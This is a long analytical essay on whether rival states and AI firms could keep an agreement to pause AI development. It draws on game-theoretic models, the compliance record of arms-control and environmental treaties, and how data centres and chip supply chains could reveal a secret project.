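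When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, keeping pace is stable, but racing regardless of the danger is not. At intermediate risk, either can be stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A threat to race forever after any breach is enough to sustain restraint here, provided both firms would rather hold back together than race each other.

Fudenberg and Koh also considered the case where a company's best model stays hidden for some time before release. The rival can't respond to progress it can't see, so a firm that cheats can build up a lead. When the risk is moderate, firms keep restraining themselves only if the delay is short enough. In this model a firm that falls behind earns less but can always speed up again, so the model leaves out the danger that a leader might get so far ahead that no one could catch up.

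### A pause between a leader and a follower

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which a secret breach can win a strategic position. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research.

Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both hold back, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each payoff is the value of the outcome multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus the cost:

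| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A country advances in secret and the rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both hold back | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. With monitoring, the leader proposes how intensively to look for breaches, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and then each decides whether to cheat.

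If the monitors find a secret advance within the response window, the other country can restart its own programme, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. The other country's threat to restart is credible because 1.0 is better than the 0.6 it would get by waiting. If the monitors find the advance too late, the country that cheated gets 3.2.

The agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it gets away with it (3.2 rather than 2.5) and loses 1.5 if the monitors find out in time (1.0 rather than 2.5). The possible loss is about twice the possible gain, so a 32% chance of detection makes cheating no better than complying:

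0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

With a 12-month response window, this requires 0.032 findings a month, a rate at which the monitors would take about 31 months on average to find a breach.

The monitoring must also cost less than the agreement is worth. Each country gains 1.5 more from holding back together than from racing. Monitoring that produces one finding a month would cost each country 27, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the response window shrinks, and the amount needed reaches this limit when the window is 6.9 months long.

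A 32% chance of detection means that 68% of attempts would succeed. The agreement holds only because countries that weigh the odds as Gan assumes don't make the attempt. If one misjudges the odds or is more willing to gamble, the monitoring will probably fail to stop it. Paying for more monitoring doesn't solve this, because even at the limit of what both countries would pay, about half of attempts would go undetected during a 12-month window. To cut that to 10%, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring to protect a gain of 1.5.

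### Why the agreement weakens with time

The follower's progress comes from its own research and from ideas that spread from the leader. In Gan's example, the leader's ideas account for 81% of that progress at the start. They help less as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

During the pause, both countries continue to add chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with and catches up sooner. The response window shrinks with the catch-up time, so deterrence requires more monitoring and the agreement becomes worth less to both sides:

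| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the payoff falls below 1.0, so a country would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The monitors could still deter cheating at month 24, but neither country would want to pay them.

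If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would remain possible until at least month 31.8. By then, so little of the 36-month pause remains that a country that cheated could not catch up before the scheduled restart, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain an agreement even at the start. A slow response also shortens the time an agreement can last. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation fails after month 10.9. It fails at the same point if the leader can restart immediately but compute doubles every three months.

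Closely matched rivals have less time to cooperate. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from the leader catches up in 4.4 months. No agreement is possible at the original cost of monitoring, though halving that cost would allow one to begin. If the two countries are also equally capable, a cheat takes the lead at once. Cooperation can then last until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive, but it can't start if six months is enough. This is discouraging for an agreement among today's leading AI companies, which are only months apart.

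All these dates depend on inputs Gan chose for illustration. The values the countries place on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the monitoring costs and chances of catastrophe are also assumptions. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also fixes the leader's window for getting away with a breach at 12 months. If that window shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

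The model also assumes that the follower wins its prize by overtaking the paused leader. But even if the leader paused for the full 36 months, it would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The game therefore only makes sense if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

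Gan shows that an agreement could hold, but not that the countries would reach one. If each country expects the other to race, each gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing course alone.

The reason for the shrinking window is more robust than the dates, because it assumes only that compute keeps growing during the pause and that more compute speeds up a secret project. An agreement that limits capability but not chips will therefore need better monitoring each year. Gan is testing proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause for five years. Better terms could make the agreement last longer. For example, verified safety research in both countries moves its end from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

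### If only one side holds back

The leader in Gan's example could pause alone for 12 months before the follower caught up. A country with a lead can therefore follow rules that slow it down without falling behind, but only for a limited time.

The kind of restraint also matters. In Gan's main scenario, which assumes very dangerous AI, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, reduces this to 29%. Limiting capability research to 5% of the leader's compute throughout, and spending 25% on safety, reduces it to 41%. But a rule that slows the leader only when the monthly risk reaches a ceiling raises the probability to 97%, because most of the delay comes late, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems.

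These figures assume that the first country to complete its AI development ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, catastrophe is 94% likely even if the leader pauses for a year. A country's restraint can reduce the danger from its own AI but does little about the danger from a rival's.

### Should states race?

People who want their country to race to build AGI usually assume that it could be built soon, that it will give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Some add that faster progress would bring medical and economic benefits sooner, and that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope of an international safety treaty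 "fanciful".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of these assumptions for the sake of argument and still reject racing. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma in the table above and change its payoffs in three steps.

They first reduce the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Humans could lose control of AI, someone could use it to seize power, or a state could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. Faster AI development could also unsettle nuclear deterrence, for example by helping one side find the other's submarines. Making AI follow instructions would not remove the political dangers.

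They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring a decisive advantage. A rival might steal the winner's model, sabotage its data centres or stay close enough behind to defend itself. If AI improved very quickly, the winner could also lose control of its own systems. They also raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce the dangers further and make war less likely.

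The result is a stag hunt, a game named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each prefers the stag but will go after a hare if the other seems likely to leave. With these payoffs, a state does best to hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. After the first two, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Restraint becomes the better choice only when its payoff rises above 3, which assumes that states can cooperate well enough to raise it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that cooperation would need verification and strong enforcement. Their table shows that a good agreement would attract both sides, but not that either side could trust it.

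They also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. In 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI was under way, but that claim looks weaker now. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes intense competition between the United States and China that has brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill.

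Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask whether an agreement would last once two powers had joined it. Their proposal relies on security devices fitted to AI chips, which could prove to outsiders how a country had used the chips or stop it from using them in forbidden ways. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1. Winning a race is worth U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If D is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and W is the cheat's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, the agreement is stable when

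U × (1 − D) × W < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe might be 10%. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection would keep that chance close to 50%, because the rival could join the race before falling far behind.

If the danger is great enough, even a certain winner would prefer to comply. From the inequality, this happens when D exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is 33% if winning is worth 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/U, which doesn't follow from their inequality.)

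The value of winning matters more than anything else in this model. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state content with what it has would value winning at about 1, and a state that always wanted more territory and resources might value it at 2 to 10. If a state values winning at 2 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, it gains by cheating when its chance of winning is above 56%. At 5, the threshold falls to 22%, so a state would cheat even if its rival detected the breach immediately and had an equal chance of winning the race.

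The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. Most governments would rather lose to another country than see everyone die, so racing is somewhat more tempting than the formula implies.

An agreement could rely on chips that physically block forbidden uses or on chips that only report them, and both carry risks. If one country finds a way around the block, its rival's chips remain restricted, so the cheat may build up a larger lead than it would if the chips only reported violations. With chips that only report, both countries keep large amounts of unrestricted compute. This lets them respond to a breach at once, but it also means the collapse of the agreement could set off a very fast race.

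### When fear makes restraint the better choice

In all the models, enough fear of catastrophe can change rivals' incentives, but how much is enough varies from model to model. In a simplified race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop AI safely earn 59 each on average. A player who develops it unsafely while the other is careful earns 121.6, unless a disaster wipes out the earnings. If the chance of disaster is 40%, the unsafe player earns 73 on average, so being unsafe is the better choice. At 60%, that average falls to 49, and developing safely is better.

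Restraint becomes stable in that game once the risk of disaster reaches about 51.5%. But a careful player facing an unsafe one earns only 5.4, so being unsafe remains the best response to an unsafe rival until the risk reaches about 92%. Between those two levels of risk, each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

A 51.5% risk is far above what most experts expect. In a 2023 survey cited by Aarne and Petrie, half of 2,778 machine-learning researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. But a disaster in that game costs a player only its earnings. A smaller risk can be enough if a catastrophe is much worse than losing a race.

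*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all valuable mental work. How a state should act depends on how bad it thinks losing control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be.

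For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

- If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state prefers to pause if the other does and to race if the other races.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

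If losing safely were worth 30% of winning, a mutual pause would be stable from about 0.8. In an unequal race, the leader can pause while the state behind it races, because the laggard sees its one chance to overtake. Root (2026) uses another model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

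Fear of a race gives a state a strong reason to sign an agreement, but it can also weaken the agreement by making a breach harder to punish. When Gan replaces the milder risks in the game with those of the dangerous scenario, a race at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather let a cheat get ahead than join such a race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

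The outcome in all these models depends on what governments believe about the risk, not on the actual risk. Roussel and colleagues think concern is growing and point to public warnings by leading researchers, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. But a state can be concerned enough to study a risk and still be unwilling to give up a lead. Chatham House sees little sign of a shared assessment of the risk. It reports that Washington would rather shield its AI industry than restrict it, and that Beijing cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training.

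To keep an agreement, both sides must be afraid enough of losing control of very powerful AI, though they don't need to agree about everything else. If one government thinks it can control such AI, it will race. A more worried government that knows this has to choose between racing too and falling behind.

Concentration of power is a harder problem than loss of control because the rivals don't share the danger. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, both sides have the same reason to stop. Unchecked power is bad for the loser but may be what the winner wants. Someone who fears only a rival's victory has a reason to race, and would have a stronger one if researchers showed that advanced AI was easy to control.

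### Who inside each state gains from the race?

Most of these models treat a state as one person with one set of interests, which Roussel and colleagues list among the limits of their work. But a ruling party that wants to win the next election may choose policies that harm the country in the long run. Gan also doesn't model governments and AI companies together.

This omission matters because a race can harm a country while benefiting its leaders. Katzke and Futerman (2024) count damage to liberal democracy among the main dangers of a race to superintelligence, along with war and loss of control. A president who wanted to escape elections and courts might welcome that damage. A secret AI programme would offer such a leader power over rivals at home as well as abroad.

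Suppose the extra power at home leads a ruler to value a successful breach at 5 instead of the 3.2 in Gan's payoffs, while the other payoffs stay the same. Deterring the ruler would then take a 62.5% chance of detection, nearly twice as much as before. But the most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives only a 49% chance, even in the first months of the pause, so an agreement that suited both countries would fail because of the ruler's ambition.

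Companies can have similar reasons to keep a race going. A pause threatens the value of a firm whose investors expect rapid progress, and the firm can lobby its government to refuse or leave an agreement. Chatham House cites a report that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. A company might also break the rules without its government's knowledge. The rival state could easily mistake this for cheating by the government and restart its own programme.

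Other people in the same country, including generals and engineers, may lose from a breach even if the country gains. They have reasons to expose a secret programme, and some would be in a position to know about it. The models don't include these reasons.

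## Have states kept comparable agreements in the past?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly ran the world's biggest biological weapons programme until the Soviet state collapsed. This was the largest known breach of an arms treaty, and an insider exposed it only after more than fourteen years. Rivals have kept other agreements better. Compliance has depended largely on what a state could gain by cheating, what others could see and who could respond.

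### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States renounced such weapons in 1969, and Britain then proposed the treaty. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its right to inspect sites.

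Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that also made vaccines. Biopreparat had 25,000 to 32,000 staff at its peak, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*.

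The military wanted the weapons, but some of the people who promoted them had other motives. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the role of Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. He reportedly said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully fund one weapon. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to the generals, so a few scientists and officers could commit the country to a breach that served their own interests.

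Soviet officials also distrusted the American renunciation. The KGB told weapons scientists that the United States still had a secret programme. When four Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories in 1972, their leader complained that the visit was superficial. American intelligence had also used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing programme, though Leitenberg concluded from interviews that these did not affect the Soviet decision.

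In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the laboratories, defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the officials who had run it in their posts. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to visitors, but the talks on how to do so ended in 1996 without success. The three main laboratories were still closed to visitors in 2014. In April 2021, as the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention* reports, the United States explicitly assessed for the first time that Russia had an offensive programme, but it raised no formal concern under the treaty. A formal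 complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

The breach lasted so long without disaster partly because the weapons didn't give Moscow a decisive advantage. Soviet bombs and sprayers could not deliver them to the American mainland beyond Alaska, and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear safeguards

Inspectors can't reliably detect violations if they can visit only the places a government chooses to show them. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Before 1991, its inspectors in practice went only to sites that governments had declared. They regularly visited Iraq's main research centre at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings there. Iraq came very close to getting nuclear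 weapons, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Other countries learned how close only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. Even then, Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

In 1997, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and test the surroundings for traces of nuclear work.

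North Korea's case shows that detecting violations achieves little when punishing them is too dangerous. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Within months, the inspectors' samples indicated that it had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. It refused to let them into two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The United States considered bombing its reactor, but that could have started a war that killed vast numbers of people in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery.

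In 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The chance of detection, p, had been high, but so was q, the chance that the offender would be beyond punishment. North Korea's artillery gave it some protection before it had a bomb, and the bomb increased that protection.

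### Why a state that complies may refuse to prove it

By 1996, Iraq had suspended the weapons programmes banned after the Gulf War, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. The United States invaded in 2003, but Iraq did not have the weapons they suspected.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam's fear of a coup. To be sure that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. Anything they learned could help the United States, which was supporting attempts to overthrow him and had already placed CIA agents in inspection teams. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam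 and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Coe and Vaynman generalise this conflict between transparency and security in a model of two states. One state may arm in secret, and the other offers it concessions for not doing so. Let τ be the chance that the second state notices secret arming. The first state will comply only if τ is high enough, and the necessary level rises if it can arm quickly or gain a lot by arming. But the access that raises τ also reveals military secrets. With too much access, the monitoring state would do better to exploit those secrets in a war or an arms race than to keep the agreement. An agreement that relies on inspection is therefore possible only if

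lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ highest τ that is safe for the inspected state

For example, if deterrence requires a 70% chance of detection, but inspections that give more than a 50% chance would expose the inspected state to attack, no inspection plan can satisfy both sides.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, however tempting the breach and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, the other side would notice a breach immediately and be no worse off than if it had never signed. Gan's model of an AI pause is less optimistic because monitoring can cost more than the agreement is worth. Coe and Vaynman treat this financial cost as negligible, while Gan leaves out the danger of exposing secrets. A real AI agreement could face both obstacles.

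The evidence for the trade-off comes from Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could see them. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so such limits would have needed inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

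Coe and Vaynman are less convincing when they argue that inspectors could have verified Iraq's disarmament before the war. They point out that an American-led team verified it afterwards. But that team worked in an occupied country, and few governments still in power would give inspectors the same access.

### The missile treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the trade-off in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos but could miss those on mobile launchers, so the treaty needed inspectors. In the early 1980s, the United States had proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but it later realised it could not accept them at its own most sensitive factories.

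American negotiators then proposed intrusive inspections at just one production plant. A sensor there would detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile decided that its military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

By 1991, the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Neither could have gained much by hiding a few, because each had thousands of other nuclear weapons and could build more if the other cheated. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of one hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the other side has none.

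The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019, citing the alleged Russian violation and China's freedom to build such missiles.

New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and included inspections. In September 2022, in its last declaration, Russia reported 1,549, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. It suspended the treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and stopped declaring its numbers. Outside experts estimated in early 2025 that Russia had deployed around 1,720 warheads, but this doesn't prove a breach, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead and the estimate did not. The treaty expired in February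 2026.

The INF Treaty and New START both eventually failed, but neither failed through a sudden secret breakout. The United States had suspected a breach of the INF Treaty for years before it left, and Russia announced its suspension of New START, so each side had time to respond.

### How the air revealed illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used in insulating foam. By 2010, countries had reported almost no new CFC-11 production for several years. Anyone who kept making it illegally could sell it for less than the permitted substitutes.

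CFC-11 escapes into the air and stays there for decades, so monitoring stations around the world can measure it. In 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that its concentration had been falling much more slowly since 2012. The team calculated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, which suggested new production.

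Stations in South Korea and Japan helped to locate the source, because they recorded more CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China. A team led by Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol combined these measurements with models of the wind and estimated in 2019 that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. This increase, which came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The scientists could not locate the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable stations.

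The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. The Chinese government stepped up inspections. By 2019, eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, roughly 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–17 level and slightly lower than before the increase began.

The breach took about five years to expose, but emissions fell only about a year later. The gains went to private manufacturers, which the Chinese government could close down and had little reason to protect. In the earlier formula, q was close to zero.

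### Did the successful treaties require much?

States keep most of the treaties they sign, usually with little enforcement. Some scholars conclude that punishment hardly matters. They attribute most breaches to unclear wording, weak administration or economic upheaval, and so think advice and financial help work better than sanctions.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance is high but reject this conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine an orchestra that makes no more mistakes after its rehearsals are cut, perhaps because it has switched to easier music.

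They measure the depth of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by restoring high tariffs for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% reduction. As the reductions get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying, and even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37%.

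Several treaties fit this theory. SALT I, the first American–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, largely froze the number of land-based launchers at existing levels. SALT II would have let nuclear arsenals grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the early reductions in CFC emissions came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. New START didn't require Russia to cut its deployed warheads, because the 1,537 it had when the treaty took effect were already within the limit.

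The INF Treaty and START, a 1991 agreement that cut strategic warheads by 40%, are harder to explain this way. Downs and colleagues respond that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows how many missiles it would have kept without the treaties. That is a fair point, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because they can reclassify a demanding treaty that succeeded as undemanding.

Trade agreements provide better evidence. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against cheats almost automatic. Under the previous rules, an accused country could block retaliation, and member countries had used sanctions only once.

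The naval treaties of the 1920s don't fit either theory well. Coe and Vaynman consider them a success because states could not hide battleships. Downs and colleagues identify the Washington Naval Treaty as the arms agreement with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons instead of the permitted 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. These accounts are compatible, since foreign observers could count ships but had trouble weighing them. Inspectors of an AI agreement might similarly be able to count chips without knowing what the chips were computing.

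A ban on building more capable AI would be a deep agreement, because companies and states would be giving up what they are racing to build. Good compliance with rules on publishing safety plans would therefore be weak evidence that they would keep to a ban.

### Ferguson and the sceptics

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws a hopeful lesson from the Cold War. He compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In spring 2026, American companies had models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and China had no equivalent. Ferguson fears that China might try to take control of Taiwan's chip industry before the United States could use such a lead against China.

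Ferguson therefore wants the two countries to agree to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons. He also wants American AI companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He thinks the United States would benefit from restraint too, because it already spends more on interest payments than on defence and can't easily afford an arms race.

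By Ferguson's own account, the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. It was behind and vulnerable to attack in the 1950s and chose to arm, yet Ferguson argues that being in that position gives China a reason to negotiate now. He also doesn't explain how the United States and China would check each other's compliance. They would have little time to negotiate, because Anthropic estimates, in a figure Ferguson cites, that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

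Sceptics see the same history as a warning. Koonin, as noted earlier, concludes that states comply only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while Russia and China want to overturn it.

States with opposed aims can keep arms agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed aims in 1987 and still destroyed a whole class of missiles. A survey of past agreements in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* also finds that arms control is possible when relations are tense. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state's aims don't matter if others can see a breach quickly enough, because the agreement doesn't rely on trust. Still, some states will sign a treaty they intend to break, as the Soviet Union did in 1972. The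 missile treaties are evidence that rules can restrain a powerful state, but they held when cheating would have brought only a modest gain.

### How AI compares with the four cases

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | What others could see | Who could respond | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Secret weapons, and funding for those who made them | Very little until a scientist defected | The United States and Britain, through diplomatic pressure | The Soviet programme broke the treaty for its first 17 years |
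| Nuclear safeguards | A bomb, and protection from attack | Declared sites, and more after 1991 | The UN Security Council and the United States | Iraq lost its programme after a war; North Korea got the bomb |
| INF Treaty and New START | A modest military advantage | Silos from space, and other weapons through inspections | Each side, by building more weapons | The limits mostly held for years, then both treaties collapsed |
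| Montreal Protocol (CFC-11) | Cheaper foam | The gas itself, from abroad | The Chinese government | Emissions rose for several years and fell soon after exposure |

In AI, as in biology, the same work has civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to limit a dangerous technology without losing its benefits. An AI project could also be hidden inside an ordinary company, as the Soviet Union hid biological weapons work inside Biopreparat. But the largest AI projects need far more specialised equipment than a biological laboratory does.

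That equipment makes AI more like nuclear technology, because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make. A declared data centre could still run a forbidden project alongside its normal work, as Tuwaitha did. The nuclear cases also come closest to matching the strong incentive to cheat on AI rules, because a state that cheats successfully may be safe from punishment.

Like the missile race, the AI race between the United States and China has two main rivals, each able to respond to the other. As with missiles, inspections would expose valuable secrets, because data centres may hold a company's best models or a government's military work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them in, but that most other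 verification methods need years of development. A fixed stock of AI chips, unlike a fixed stock of missiles, becomes more useful as researchers find better ways to train models.

Rules for AI companies have most in common with the Montreal Protocol, because a government can usually punish a company that cheats. That advantage disappears if the government wants the company to succeed, or if the company becomes too powerful to punish. Outsiders would also have to rely on evidence such as chip purchases and electricity use, because AI development releases no distinctive gas that a foreign monitoring station could measure.

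## Could a secret breach be detected in time?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make and which together draw as much electricity as a town. Koonin's claim that AI development leaves no trace comparable to enriched uranium is therefore wrong about the equipment. It is closer to the truth about how the equipment is used, because outsiders can see a data centre without knowing what it is computing.

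### What outsiders can see

Advanced AI chips depend on a handful of suppliers. Besides TSMC, these include the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of machines that print the finest circuits, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. A secret factory for frontier chips is therefore unlikely in the near future.

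Large data centres are even harder to miss. *Data centers*, a public database run by the research institute Epoch AI, covers 99 sites whose computing equipment can together draw 15.7 gigawatts, more than New York City at its peak. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts (MW). It has as much computing power as 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a unit of measurement. Newer chips count as more than one H100 each.

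Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute finds and measures data centres. Researchers start from news reports, company announcements and permits, then look at satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. When they read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they located the sites by looking for buildings like the ones they had already identified in Indiana.

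They also estimate how much power a site uses from the number and size of its cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. In other checks, the estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of the reference value.

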